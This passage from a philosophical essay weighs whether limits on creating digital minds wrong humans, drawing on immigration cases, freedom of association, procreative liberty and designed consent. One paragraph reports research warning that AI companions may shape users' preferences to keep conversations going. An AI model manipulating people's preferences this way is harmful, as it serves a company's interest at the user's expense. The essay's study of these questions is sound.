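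Muñoz was already married, and nobody disputed her right to be. The majority thought she was claiming a further right, to live with her foreign husband in the United States, and that such a right would need deep roots in the nation's history and tradition. It found none. Congress had often favoured spouses, but as a matter of generosity, and it had never exempted them from rules about crime and security. The opinion quotes Gouverneur Morris, who made a comparison like Wellman's at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 when he said that "every Society from a great nation down to a club" may set conditions for new members.

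Barrett also argued that the refusal harmed Muñoz only indirectly, because the visa applicant was her husband. If indirect harm were enough, a wife might claim a right to challenge her husband's posting to a military base overseas. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Rules Spousal Immigration Is Not a Right*, the three dissenting justices and other critics feared that the decision would weaken the right to same-sex marriage, though the majority said the decision cast no doubt on any precedent protecting marriage.

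The European Court of Human Rights reached a more mixed result in *Abdulaziz, Cabales and Balkandali v. United Kingdom* (1985). Three women lawfully settled in Britain had married men from other countries, and the government would not let the husbands join them or stay. Quimbee's *Abdulaziz and Others v. United Kingdom*, a summary for law students, explains that the British rules were meant to protect jobs at a time of high unemployment and were stricter about husbands than about wives. The court held that the right to respect for family life does not oblige a state to accept a couple's choice of country, and that the women had not shown that they couldn't live with their husbands abroad. But it found that Britain had discriminated by sex.

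Britain complied by making the rules stricter for wives. A couple who win only on equality may therefore gain nothing, because a government can achieve equality by refusing everyone. Judge Thór Vilhjálmsson agreed with the result on family life, but he found in a concurring opinion that Britain had failed to respect the women's family life and was justified in doing so. He thereby accepted that the women had lost something that counted, which Scalia did not accept in Fauzia Din's case.

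In all four cases, officials decided the foreigner's application, and the citizen suffered as a result. Laws on hiring and shelter restrict the citizen directly. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made it illegal for American employers to knowingly hire a foreigner who lacks permission to work, and those who make a practice of it can go to prison for up to six months. Even this law is more lenient in the home than in business. Its regulations exempt sporadic domestic work, so a family may pay an unauthorised neighbour to babysit now and then.

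A French farmer, Cédric Herrou, did better than any of the American citizens. A court had convicted him for helping migrants who had crossed the border from Italy and lodging them on his land. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that fraternity, part of the national motto, has constitutional force, and that people are therefore free to help others for humanitarian reasons, whether or not those others are in the country legally. The Council still allowed the legislature to punish people who help migrants cross the border. On the same principle, a state could protect people who take in existing digital minds and still punish people who create new ones.

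### Reading the cases as moral evidence

*Muñoz* does not show that a woman's wish to live with her husband has little moral weight. The majority asked whether a right had deep roots in American history, and that history includes many things that most Americans now reject. In *Din*, Scalia relied partly on a 1907 law that stripped American women of their citizenship if they married foreigners. He admitted that modern moral judgment rejects the law's premises but still counted it against Fauzia Din. The judges in *Mandel* refused to weigh the professors' interest because they thought the American system left that job to the executive, so their decision doesn't show how much the interest should count.

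How the claims rank also depends on a constitution's wording. The Court accepted that the professors' own rights were at stake but did not accept this for Sandra Muñoz, although hardly anyone thinks a conference matters more than a marriage. The Constitution mentions speech, in the First Amendment, but not living with a spouse.

The cases are better evidence on practical points. *Mandel* shows that numbers are a real problem, because a rule that favoured anyone with a willing host would favour nearly everyone. But officials can handle many such requests one by one. In 1969, the Attorney General received 4,993 waiver requests that a consular officer or the State Department had already endorsed, and he granted all but nine. Congress also treats marriage as a strong claim by exempting citizens' spouses from some of the numerical limits on immigration, although the Constitution does not require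 it to.

The reasoning in *Muñoz* would in any case give little support to a creation limit. It relies on the political branches' long-standing power over foreigners at the border, but a mind made in Ohio does not cross a border. It also relies on the idea that refusing an applicant harms the citizen only indirectly. A creation limit involves no applicant and directly restricts what Ruth, or the developer she pays, may do. If direct restrictions need more justification than indirect ones, this favours Ruth. It is doubtful how much the distinction should matter morally, though, since Muñoz and her husband still ended up in different countries.

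An American court would probably still reject Ruth's claim, because marriage to digital minds has no deep roots in the nation's history. Such a ruling would be very weak evidence about whether the law wrongs her.

### Why spouses come before friends

Most countries that favour citizens' spouses in immigration do much less for citizens' friends. Philosophers disagree about whether this is fair, and the answer affects which requests for digital minds deserve special treatment.

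In *Immigration, Association, and the Family* (2010), Matthew Lister argues that a just state owes it to its own citizens to admit their family members. He agrees with Wellman that freedom of association matters to immigration, but thinks it is strongest in intimate relationships, where it supports admission. A right to form a family is worth little to a citizen who can't live with the person she married. A defender of Lister's view can add that most spouses want to share a home and perhaps bring up children in it, while friends can stay close through visits and calls.

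Luara Ferracioli disagrees in *Family Migration Schemes and Liberal Neutrality* (2016). She argues that the reasons for favouring romantic and family ties apply just as well to close friends or to two people who make art together. Liberal states are supposed to be neutral about what makes a life good, so they cannot assume that romance is worth more than friendship. She concludes that if a liberal state gives priority to every relationship of equal value, it will have to admit many more people, and its right to exclude will shrink. If it does not, it has no good reason to favour families.

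Caleb Yong's *Caring Relationships and Family Migration Schemes* (2016) suggests a narrower criterion, basing the claim on caring relationships, in which people look after each other's needs over a long period. Spouses usually have such a relationship, but so do some friends, and a couple who have barely spoken for ten years do not. The drawback is that officials would have to find out who really cares for whom, which is harder than checking a marriage certificate. Officials already ask intrusive questions to detect sham marriages, and a test of friendship would probably be more intrusive.

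Ferracioli seems right about the value of the relationships. It is hard to explain to two elderly women who have shared a house for thirty years why a couple who married last spring should come first. The best defence of the usual practice is that people typically have one spouse and several friends. But a state worried about numbers could let each citizen name one person, without asking whether they were in love. If it allowed each human one digital mind on the same terms, Ruth could use her place for a husband and someone else could use hers for a friend. The freight company would get no place, because thousands of copies of a route planner are not in a caring relationship with a firm.

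### One partner or a kind of partner

Sandra Muñoz wanted to live with Luis Asencio-Cordero, and a different husband would not have been a substitute. Niko Kolodny explains why in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003). On his account, to love someone is partly to value your relationship with them, which includes a shared history. A stranger with the same looks and jokes lacks that history, so he can't take the beloved's place.

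Ruth's position under a creation limit is different, because nobody has made her companion yet. She has no history with him, and she wants a kind of partner rather than a particular individual. Her claim is closer to that of a single woman who would like to be free to marry a foreigner but has not met one. In *Abdulaziz, Cabales and Balkandali v United Kingdom*, the European court said that a genuine marriage counts as family life even before the couple have settled into a life together. That still requires a couple who have already met.

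A claim to a kind of partner can still be serious. If a state forbade its citizens to marry Catholics, it would wrong even those who had never met a Catholic. It would insult Catholics and narrow everyone else's choice in a very personal matter. When no digital minds exist, Ruth can complain only that her choice is narrowed, and how much that harms her depends on what else could make her happy. If she would be nearly as content with a human husband, she loses an option she would have liked. Some people may not have that alternative. Neil McArthur and Markie Twist, in *The Rise of Digisexuality* (2017), describe people whose sexual identity centres on technology. If Ruth can love only a digital mind, telling her that she can marry a human is like telling a gay man that he can marry a woman.

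Her claim would be much stronger if her companion already existed. People can become attached to one particular AI system. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app for creating AI companions, removed the feature that let users have erotic conversations with them. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users tended to feel that their companion's identity had been lost, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less than the original. This is good evidence that users were attached to someone or something in particular, but it is no evidence that the companion had a mind or returned the feeling.

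Suppose that Ruth has spent five years with a companion like this, which has no mind, and now wants a developer to build a digital mind from it. She would say that she wants *him* and nobody else, and the new mind could remember every conversation they had. But if the old system had no experiences, only Ruth went through the courtship that the new mind would remember. On Kolodny's account, her relationship with him would be just beginning. Owen's case looks similar but is stronger in this respect, because his mother did live through the history they shared. The emulation might therefore be the person he shared it with, though this is uncertain.

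Copying makes the idea of an irreplaceable partner harder to apply. If the server that runs Ruth's husband burns down and she restores him from last night's backup, she may feel that she has him back, with one day missing. If the developer runs two copies of him, both remember the wedding. At first Ruth would have no reason to prefer either, but she could come to love one in particular as their experiences diverge. Even so, a digital stranger would not adequately replace her husband, so a state could not delete him and offer her another model.

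Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could be a partner in the full sense. Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank, in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017), identify three things that people tend to want from love: to be a good match, to be valued as the particular person they are, and to have a partner who is steadfastly committed to them. A developer could easily make Ruth a good match. The other two are harder, since a companion who would have adored any customer does not seem to value Ruth in particular. (Whether a companion built to say yes has really agreed is a question for the next section.)

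John Danaher is more optimistic in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that we never see into our human friends' minds and judge them by how consistently they behave as friends, so we should judge robots by the same standard. His argument is less convincing about a system that a company trained to behave like a friend, because the training could explain the behaviour whether or not the system felt any friendship. A digital mind by definition matters for its own sake, so Ruth would have somebody to love, but that would not show that he loved her.

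Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues warn in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025) that AI systems may influence the preferences of the people who rely on them, for instance to keep a conversation going. Ruth's certainty that no human could make her happy may therefore come partly from how a company designed its AI. Human lovers change each other's preferences too, but usually not for a company's profit. This commercial influence is a reason to regulate the company, and perhaps to give Ruth's certainty less weight, but it doesn't justify forbidding the relationship.

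Scalia's answer to Fauzia Din fits Ruth better than it fitted Din, because under a creation limit Ruth may marry any willing human and the law has not separated her from anyone. A recognition limit of the kind American legislators have proposed would let Ruth and her companion live together but not marry. Din had the opposite problem, since she was married but could not live with her husband in America. If they had to choose, most couples would probably rather live together than be legally married.

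Ruth's claim is therefore stronger than the freight company's, and it would be much stronger if her companion already existed. A law that stopped new digital minds but let existing ones stay with the people who love them would avoid the most serious complaint she could make. It would not help Owen, whose mother's scan is still on a disk. If the emulation would be his mother, he is asking for a particular person with whom he has shared most of his life, and his claim against a creation limit is stronger than Ruth's.

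## Whether freedom to associate includes freedom to create the associate

A critic of closed borders can usually point to a foreigner who exists and wants to come. The comparison with immigration is weakest here, because when developers plan a settlement of humans and digital people, the digital people don't exist yet. If freedom of association covers only people who exist, a limit on creating digital minds may not restrict it at all.

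### Nobody on Jupiter

Freiman and Hidalgo's case for open borders relies on the claim that people often have to move in order to associate. They qualify this in a footnote. A government that forbade its citizens to fly to Jupiter would restrict their movement but not their freedom of association, because there is nobody on Jupiter to associate with. A defender of a creation limit can argue similarly that, in a country that has never had digital minds, a ban on making them doesn't restrict Ruth's freedom of association, because there are none there for her to associate with.

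Ruth could reply that an associate need not exist when the legislature acts. If a state forbade its citizens to marry anyone born after 2040, the law would plainly restrict association, even though none of those people exist today. But those people would be born whatever the marriage law was, and once they grew up, it would keep some couples apart. Associative freedom is a claim that others not come between two willing people. A creation limit that everyone obeys never does that, because the minds it forbids are never created.

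The second premise of the insider's objection, that a creation limit prevents relationships with digital minds, is true, but it doesn't show that the limit violates anyone's freedom to associate. Many laws prevent relationships without violating that freedom. A high tax on houses, for example, may lead couples to have fewer children, which prevents many friendships, but nobody would call the tax a restriction on freedom of association.

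Flying to Jupiter would not produce any company, whereas the engineer Ruth wants to pay would produce someone, and this difference helps her case. But the freedom to produce someone seems to be separate from the freedom to associate. Freedom of association certainly covers creating an association, such as a church or a chess club, but the worshippers and chess players already exist. A state that sterilises a couple deprives them of a son or daughter they would have loved for the rest of their lives, yet hardly anyone would say it violated their freedom of association. We would say it attacked their bodies and their freedom to have children.

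The limit might still wrong Ruth in another way if legislators adopted it because the thought of a human marrying a digital mind disgusted them. They would be using a rule about engineering to express contempt for how she wants to live. But that is a complaint about equal respect, and a legislature could avoid it by acting for better reasons. To object to the limit regardless of the legislature's reasons, Ruth needs an argument for a freedom to create digital minds.

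### The missing outsider

Sarah Fine's *Freedom of Association Is Not the Answer* contains another argument against Wellman that also depends on the outsider's existence. Wellman treats a group's choice of members as the group's own business. Fine replies that exclusion can harm the person excluded by thwarting his interests, and a decision that harms an outsider is not the group's business alone. A state may turn away a foreigner who wanted to take a job there or live with his wife. If a state prevents the creation of a digital mind, nobody exists whose interests it has thwarted in this way.

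The developers would have a stronger argument if merely possible people had claims to come into existence, but very few philosophers believe they do. Jan Narveson expressed a common view in 1973 when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A single design for a digital mind could have a vast number of variations, and if each had a claim to exist, a programmer who didn't create them might wrong more people than have ever lived.

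Some philosophers disagree with Narveson and think an extra happy life makes the world better. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Even so, someone who never exists does not miss the benefit. The good in a digital mind's life may be a reason to permit its creation, but it gives nobody a complaint against a ban. This is less of a problem for people who want a limit for the sake of digital minds, because if a company creates a mind that suffers, that mind exists and can complain.

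The objection therefore has to rest on the insiders' claim alone. Suppose that Sandra Muñoz's husband, whom the American government refused a visa, had been content to stay in El Salvador, so that the refusal thwarted only her interests. Most of us would still think she had lost something important. So an insider's claim can matter without an outsider's, though Muñoz had lost the company of a husband who already existed.

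### Creation as a kind of procreation

Liberals already recognise one freedom to bring new people into existence without the consent of those people or of the wider community. The legal scholar John Robertson gave an influential account of it in *Children of Choice* (1994). He calls it procreative liberty, the freedom to have children or to avoid having them. It is a claim against interference, so nobody has to provide a couple with fertility treatment, but a state that wants to restrict it has to show that substantial harm would otherwise follow. Robertson thinks it deserves this protection because whether people have children matters so much to their identity and to the meaning of their lives. He used it to defend IVF and surrogacy, so on his account the freedom also covers couples who need a laboratory to have children.

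If creating a digital mind is a form of procreation, Ruth and the developers have the freedom they were missing. Comparing immigration with birth has already caused trouble for defenders of a right to exclude. Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Debate*, ask whether the arguments for excluding immigrants would also let a state exclude newborn babies. Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants*, explains why they seem to. A baby, like an immigrant, starts out as a non-member. It has not helped to build the country's institutions, and existing citizens never agreed to associate with it or to take on duties towards it. If a community may refuse an immigrant for those reasons, it seems it may also refuse to make a newborn a citizen.

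Defenders of exclusion usually accept that a state may not leave anyone stateless. Carnes points out that this does not fully answer the objection, because a state could arrange for another country to take the babies it didn't want. *Citizenship for Children* describes a view that children born in the territory are a vulnerable group whose claims, like those of refugees, can override the right to exclude. Like Waldron's presumption in favour of a child who becomes conscious in a place, this view would protect a digital mind only once it existed.

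Carnes's own answer is that a state that refuses a newborn against the parents' will wrongs the parents. He takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Blake, who argues that an immigration policy that favours one race wrongs citizens of other races by treating them as inferior, even though it applies only to foreigners. Carnes argues that because the parents are already members, and raising a family is central to what most people consider a good life, their interest overrides the state's right to exclude if the child does not burden others disproportionately. If the parents consent, Carnes accepts that the state may exclude the baby. He compares this to international adoption, in which strangers abroad take over the child's care without anyone necessarily having done wrong.

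Carnes wrote the article to defend the right to exclude, but his defence has the same form as the insider's objection, since it lets the baby stay because a member wants it to. He accepts in a footnote that his argument gives at least some members a right to reunite with foreign relatives, and that the claim is likely to be stronger for a child than for an adult brother. A majority that relied on Carnes to leave births unrestricted while limiting digital minds would have to show that creating such a mind is less central to anyone's life than having a family, or that digital minds burden other people too much.

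The comparison with procreation fits some insiders much better than others. A couple who can't have children might want to bring up a digital child. They would teach it, worry about it and eventually see it leave home. Robertson understands reproduction mainly in genetic terms, so on his account they may not be procreating. But Carnes's reason for protecting parents applies to them, because they want a family and would have one.

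Ruth, however, wants a husband. If she claims a parent's freedom to create him, she also takes on a parent's role, and a parent may not marry her child. She could avoid this by having a developer create her companion and meeting him afterwards. But then the freedom to create belongs to the developer, and making a person to order for a customer is very different from starting a family. The freight company resembles a couple who have children to staff the family business. Farmers have often had children partly for their help, and we don't forbid it, but they were parents as well as employers, and the company has no plans to be a parent.

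### Bodies, numbers and ownership

Part of the case for protecting procreation comes from what a state would have to do to restrict it. Michael Walzer remarked in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) on the coercion needed to control births. At worst, a state would have to force contraception, sterilisation or abortion on its citizens. A limit on creating digital minds interferes with laboratories and computers rather than people's bodies, though searching someone's computer can still be a serious intrusion.

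If artificial wombs worked, the state could ban their use without touching anyone. But a couple who had no other way to have a child would be as childless as a couple the state had sterilised, and most of us would think they had a serious complaint. Bodily integrity therefore explains only part of procreative liberty. The rest is an interest in having and raising a child, which again helps the couple who want a digital child more than it helps Ruth.

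The comparison with having children is weaker when minds are created in large numbers, even apart from the burden on other people. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that AI reproduction could be fast, cheap and industrial, and that the makers might be firms or states without the sympathy that parents normally feel. They conclude that society must regulate it to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. We don't require human parents to hold a licence, partly because we expect most of them to love their children. A company that made ten thousand minds a week could not bring each of them up as a parent would.

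Procreative liberty also doesn't make parents the owners of their children. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that people who created an AI with human-like moral standing would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. Their duties would be similar to those of a parent to a child. A developer who claims a parent's freedom therefore has to accept something like a parent's duties, and it is hard to see how he could then sell the AI.

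Parents also choose very little about who their children become, whereas a developer might choose a mind's loyalties in advance. Robertson doubted that procreative liberty extends to deliberately diminishing a child, and making a mind that can never refuse its owner looks like deliberate diminishment.

### Designed consent

Associative freedom protects relationships between willing people, so Ruth has to claim that her companion would be willing. A developer could guarantee that willingness. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, explain what is troubling about such guarantees with a scene from Douglas Adams. A cow whose whole aim in life is to be eaten introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day. When one diner asks for a salad instead, his friends tell him that this cow, unlike the ones he usually eats, consents. Schwitzgebel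 and Garza also describe Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile and who agrees with his owner's politics, whatever they are.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating willing servants. He argues that their makers would do nothing wrong if the servants enjoyed their work, as some human dishwashers do, and still wanted to do it after careful reflection.

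Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the cow's life is worth as much as the diners', and that the cow can't see this because of how its makers designed it. They propose that anyone who creates a being with human-like moral standing should give it a proper appreciation of its own worth and a real opportunity, over time, to explore and change its values.

To explain why this opportunity matters, they compare two conscious space probes. Sun Probe wakes up and immediately dives into the Sun to collect data, with great joy, because its makers installed that wish. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, becomes a solar scientist and eventually chooses the same dive. By then the two might be identical except for their memories, but Second Probe's choice is more fully its own because it had the chance to want something else.

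Ruth's companion could resemble either probe. If he wakes up in love with her, the developer has in effect consented for him. If he first spends a few years living his own life among other people, his consent will mean much more, but he may also turn her down. At most, Ruth could have the freedom to create somebody who might one day want her company. Parents are in a similar position, since they can have a child but can't make sure the child will grow up to be their friend.

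A sceptic might answer that nobody's desires meet this standard. Evolution disposes babies to love whoever looks after them, and we don't consider their love fake. Parents also spend years trying to pass on their values. But a child can outgrow her parents' opinions, and evolution doesn't benefit from her affection. Robo-Jeeves has no real opportunity to revise his devotion, which someone installed for an owner's benefit. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that if his owner died, Robo-Jeeves would have to reorganise his desires suddenly and radically, while the owner could lose him and carry on much as before. In most marriages, by contrast, each spouse's happiness depends on the other's.

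Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive. They think designing AIs with particular motivations isn't generally wrong, and that creators should make minds that are likely to approve of having been created. But they warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard, and they would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. On this view, a developer could presumably give Ruth's companion her taste in music without doing anything wrong.

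Ruth might also say that her companion has no complaint about his design, since without it he would not exist. Robertson argued similarly that fertility treatments rarely harm the children they produce. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025) tests this defence by imagining parents who agree to have a child only if they can painlessly kill it at nine and spend the money on other things. The child is happy and might prefer nine years to none, but the parents act wrongly. Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which is uncomfortably similar to a company creating a worker in order to own it.

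These cases show that a person can be glad to exist and still be wronged, but not that a happy companion with a built-in fondness for Ruth is wronged as seriously. Schwitzgebel suggests that creating happy slaves is perhaps less wrong than farming people for their organs. He also expects classical utilitarians, who judge actions by the balance of pleasure over suffering, to reject his view, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure.

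None of this justifies a complete ban on its own. A licence could require that a new mind be given time to form its own values and a practical way to leave. An insider who appeals to freedom of association has little reason to object, since her claim depends on the mind's willingness to associate, which such a licence protects.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also make a recommendation that comes closer to a ban, advising designers not to create any AI if it is unclear whether it deserves the moral consideration we give humans. If we gave such a system full consideration, we might sacrifice people for a machine with no interests at all, and if we didn't, we might enslave or kill someone who matters as much as we do. They admit that this policy might be quite restrictive, but they think caution is easier to justify because creating such AI is likely to be optional, in the sense that probably nothing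 too horrible would happen if we refrained.

The point about optional acts is a risky argument for a majority that wants a ban, because having a child is optional in the same sense for most couples, and we don't conclude that the state may forbid it. The argument about unclear moral standing is better, because it doesn't apply to babies. But it is advice to designers, and we sometimes have good reason to advise against something without having good reason to forbid it.

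### Minds that already exist

Suppose a company abroad has already made a digital companion who wants to move to a computer in Ruth's house, but her state prohibits the creation and import of digital minds. The footnote about Jupiter no longer applies, and Fine's argument applies again, since refusing the companion entry would thwart his interests as well as Ruth's.

The way he would travel makes the law harder to write. Moving a program often means copying it to a new machine and deleting the original, so officials might say that Ruth was creating a new mind. Bostrom and Shulman think a transfer between computers can preserve what matters to a mind in surviving. If they are right, a creation limit that covered the transfer would work as a border control, and the state would need to defend it as one.

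A paused mind also exists in the relevant sense. If a company stops a digital mind and stores its complete state, the mind has no experiences until someone restarts it. A patient under general anaesthetic may have none either, but a hospital may not leave him unconscious just because he isn't objecting. The paused mind has memories and plans, and perhaps a friend waiting for it. A law against restarting it would wrong the mind and any such friend, so a creation limit should exempt restarts.

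Owen's mother is a harder case because nobody has run her scan yet. If the emulation would be a new person, that person has no claim to be created. But Bostrom and Shulman believe that a human can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. On their view, she resembles the paused mind, and the ban thwarts her interest in waking up as well as Owen's interest in seeing her. She also doesn't raise the problem of designed consent, since an ordinary human life formed her values.

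Before a mind is copied, only the original exists to give consent. Suppose the freight company's worker agrees on Monday to be copied a hundred times. On Tuesday, a hundred workers wake up and remember agreeing. This looks better than installed consent, because the original could have refused. But a company can get the same result by making the offer to ten thousand different minds, finding one that will work all day for nothing, and copying that one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until there was an enormous exploited underclass. So one worker's agreement does not settle whether a state should allow the copies. A stored backup is different, because it adds nobody to the population while it stays in storage.

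### The developers' settlement

A creation limit would not stop the developers from living with one another. If digital minds already existed abroad and wanted to join them, a state that refused would have to justify this to both the developers and the minds it kept out. But the developers also want to create their neighbours, and freedom of association doesn't give them that right.

The developers' comparison with communes helps them a little. Communes have traditionally grown by recruiting adults and having children. They could not manufacture adults who already shared the founders' beliefs, so the tradition is no precedent for doing so. If some of the developers want to bring up digital children in their own homes, they can make the same serious claim as the childless couple, but procreative liberty gives them little support for creating five hundred adult residents in time for the opening.

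The developers' design of the residents also affects whether the settlement can show that humans and digital people can live together well. If the residents start out content because the developers made them that way, their contentment is no evidence of this. The residents have to be able to come to dislike the place and leave. A digital resident can leave only if another host will run it, so the developers would have to arrange for one before creating anyone.

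A state could reasonably require as much, and could start the settlement with a small number of residents who had time to grow up. The developers would have little ground to complain. A total ban would be a greater loss, especially to those who wanted to be parents, and it would rule out a way of living that nobody has tried. But the people it affected would lose less than a citizen does when the state keeps her husband out, and a majority with a good independent reason could probably justify it.

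Some of the first digital residents might later want children and ask for permission to create other digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that digital reproduction may require different rules because digital minds are easy to copy. A limit of one or two children might satisfy that concern. A complete ban would be harder to justify to a digital resident, who has no other way to have a family, than to most of the settlement's human founders.

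## What the association costs everyone else

Most people in the freight company's country will never meet one of its route planners. But if the planners are digital minds, the police and the courts have to respond when one of them reports that a manager is deleting its memories. That costs money, and people who never wanted digital workers will pay part of it. The case for freedom of association is strongest when an association affects only the people in it. The insider's objection is compatible with a community having other reasons for a limit, and the burden that new minds place on everyone else is an obvious one.

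### Blake on unwanted obligations

In *Immigration, Jurisdiction, and Exclusion*, Blake (2013) defends a right to exclude without relying on a freedom to choose associates. He starts from how states divide the work of upholding human rights, which Lamey illustrates with French examples in *The Jurisdiction Argument for Immigration Control*. Every state has to respect everyone's rights, so the United States may not kill French citizens in France. But it doesn't have to provide them with health care there, because protecting and fulfilling people's rights is mainly the job of the state they are in. If a Frenchwoman moves to America, Americans acquire new duties, such as helping to pay for the police who protect her and serving on juries that try people who attack her.

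Blake thinks we have a presumptive right not to have others impose obligations on us without our consent. So Americans may refuse to take on these duties, and their government may turn the Frenchwoman away. But it may not send someone back to a country that fails to protect her rights.

The argument is about duties, not expense. Americans have to protect the Frenchwoman even if she is a millionaire who pays her taxes and uses no social programmes. Blake compares an immigrant who imposes only light duties to a burglar who tidies the house, because the burglar had no right to come in even if the owner ends up better off.

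Breaking in is wrong only if the house belongs to someone else, so the comparison assumes what Blake set out to show, that residents have a similar right to refuse a newcomer. *Can liberalism justify immigration restrictions?* makes a related complaint, that the argument depends on an implicit premise and is circular. According to course notes from Pomona College, Blake himself says in a later book only that his principle might be defensible and that he cannot show that it is.

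Blake's argument applies better to a limit on creating digital minds than to some immigration bans, because a mind that nobody has created doesn't need any state's protection. A mind that already exists and can't run anywhere else would fall under his exception.

Protecting digital minds might also impose unfamiliar duties. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else noticing. They think society may need something like child protection services for such minds. Among other things, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the search. Even so, many people would mind such a search more than an extra day of jury service.

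### Children, tribes and horses

Hidalgo (2014), in *Immigration Restrictions and the Right to Avoid Unwanted Obligations*, denies that people have the right Blake describes. He imagines a woman called Rebecca who has a child. The child grows up to be decent and productive, and nobody is worse off. Rebecca's fellow citizens never agreed to protect this child, but now they have to. If people had a right to avoid unwanted obligations, Rebecca would have violated it.

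In another of Hidalgo's examples, members of an isolated rainforest tribe have children, and everyone on earth acquires a duty not to harm them. In another, a man called Jon breeds several hundred horses and treats them well, and everyone acquires a duty not to torture them for fun. It would be absurd to say that the tribe or Jon had violated the rights of the rest of humanity.

Blake had considered births and replied that people's right to control their own bodies matters more than his right to avoid duties towards their children. Hidalgo answers that this explains only why nobody may stop Rebecca. Blake's reply still implies that she presumptively violated her neighbours' rights, and Hidalgo thinks she didn't violate them even presumptively.

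The reply about bodies doesn't help the freight company, since it can create a worker without using anyone's body. It doesn't help Jon either, yet he doesn't need the world's permission to breed horses. His business is the closest of Hidalgo's cases to the company's, because he creates beings that matter for their own sake, and he does it for profit.

A defender of Blake might say that Jon's horses only require strangers to leave them alone, but digital workers would require police and courts. Hidalgo notes that duties to protect people usually cost more than duties not to harm them. Blake can't rely on this difference, though, because he says his argument isn't about costs.

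Blake supports his principle mainly with a variation on an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up attached to a sick violinist who needs your kidneys. In Blake's version, a violinist can oblige someone to support her by touching them. One violinist already has a supporter but would prefer you. Most of us agree with Blake that she may not touch you. Hidalgo explains this without a general right to avoid obligations, on the grounds that nobody has to bear a very heavy burden for a stranger who already has enough help.

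Hidalgo's explanation is the better one. If supporting the violinist took five seconds a year, it would be odd to insist on a right to refuse. But the majority can use his explanation too, because if heavy burdens can justify a refusal, a large enough number of digital minds might justify a limit. Buechel (2017), in *A Presumptive Right to Exclude*, rejects Blake's argument as it stands and moves from imposed obligations to a threshold. Some threshold would suit digital minds, since the first emulation adds very little to anyone's duties, but the ten-millionth might arrive when the courts are already full.

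We also have to subtract what the newcomers contribute. Lamey points out that immigrants can lighten a society's existing obligations, for instance by making public goods cheaper to provide per person. A digital worker who earned a wage and paid tax might do the same. Under a law like the Ohio bill, which gives an AI system's earnings to the person responsible for it, the public would have to collect that tax from the company.

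### Wages and public spending

Many people who oppose immigration worry less about duties than about jobs and taxes. Freiman and Hidalgo, in *The Costs of Immigration Are the Price of Liberalism*, doubt that immigrants are a net burden on the taxpayer, but grant it for the sake of argument. They point out that citizens impose the same costs on each other. Someone who enrols in a philosophy PhD is more likely to need unemployment benefits later. Someone who converts to an extreme form of minimalism might quit his job, burn his possessions and give away his land, and then need public help with food and health care. Liberals still think both are free to do these things.

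They treat wages the same way. If many highly paid lawyers burn out and become baristas, existing baristas will earn less, but a liberal state may not forbid the lawyers to change careers. There is evidence that men's wages fell when women entered the workforce in large numbers, but that was a bad reason to keep women out. Companies may also move work abroad or automate it, even though automation makes native workers worse off, "at least in the short run".

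Suppose the freight company employs a human dispatcher to plan routes. The company is already allowed to replace her with an unconscious program, and she would lose the same job and salary as if it had hired a digital mind. A ban on digital minds would protect her only if no ordinary software could do the work. Anyone who wants to protect her wages therefore has a reason to restrict automation generally, but only a weak reason to restrict digital minds in particular.

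The comparison with baristas is less reassuring, because the number of lawyers is limited and each of them has to pay rent. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what happens if companies keep producing digital minds until one more would earn only enough to cover its running costs. Wages could then fall towards that level, which may be too low to keep a human alive. The phrase "at least in the short run" is also comforting only if displaced workers can move to other jobs. If the company's rivals can copy a digital mind that does those jobs too, the short run could last for the rest of the dispatcher's career.

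Unconscious software might do all this too, so falling wages still don't distinguish the two cases, but public spending does. A digital mind may have a claim to police protection and income support, which an unconscious route planner does not. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a country that pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken most of the jobs. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, and their number grows quickly, equal payments would soon have to shrink until humans couldn't live on them. If the state instead paid whoever would benefit most, nearly all the money would go to digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

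Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make possible so much wealth that even a ten-thousandth of all resources might satisfy most of what humans want. But humans might not reliably receive their share, and a majority could reasonably worry about this even if it accepted that the economy would grow.

Creating a household's first digital mind is comparable to having a child, but the comparison soon fails because digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would almost certainly restrict how fast people could reproduce, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Our present rules on births can be permissive partly because pregnancy takes nine months and most parents want only a few children.

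### How many digital minds there might be

In the abstract of *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050. But in the report's summary, he says there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He warns in both places that the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, so the true number could be a hundred times larger or smaller.

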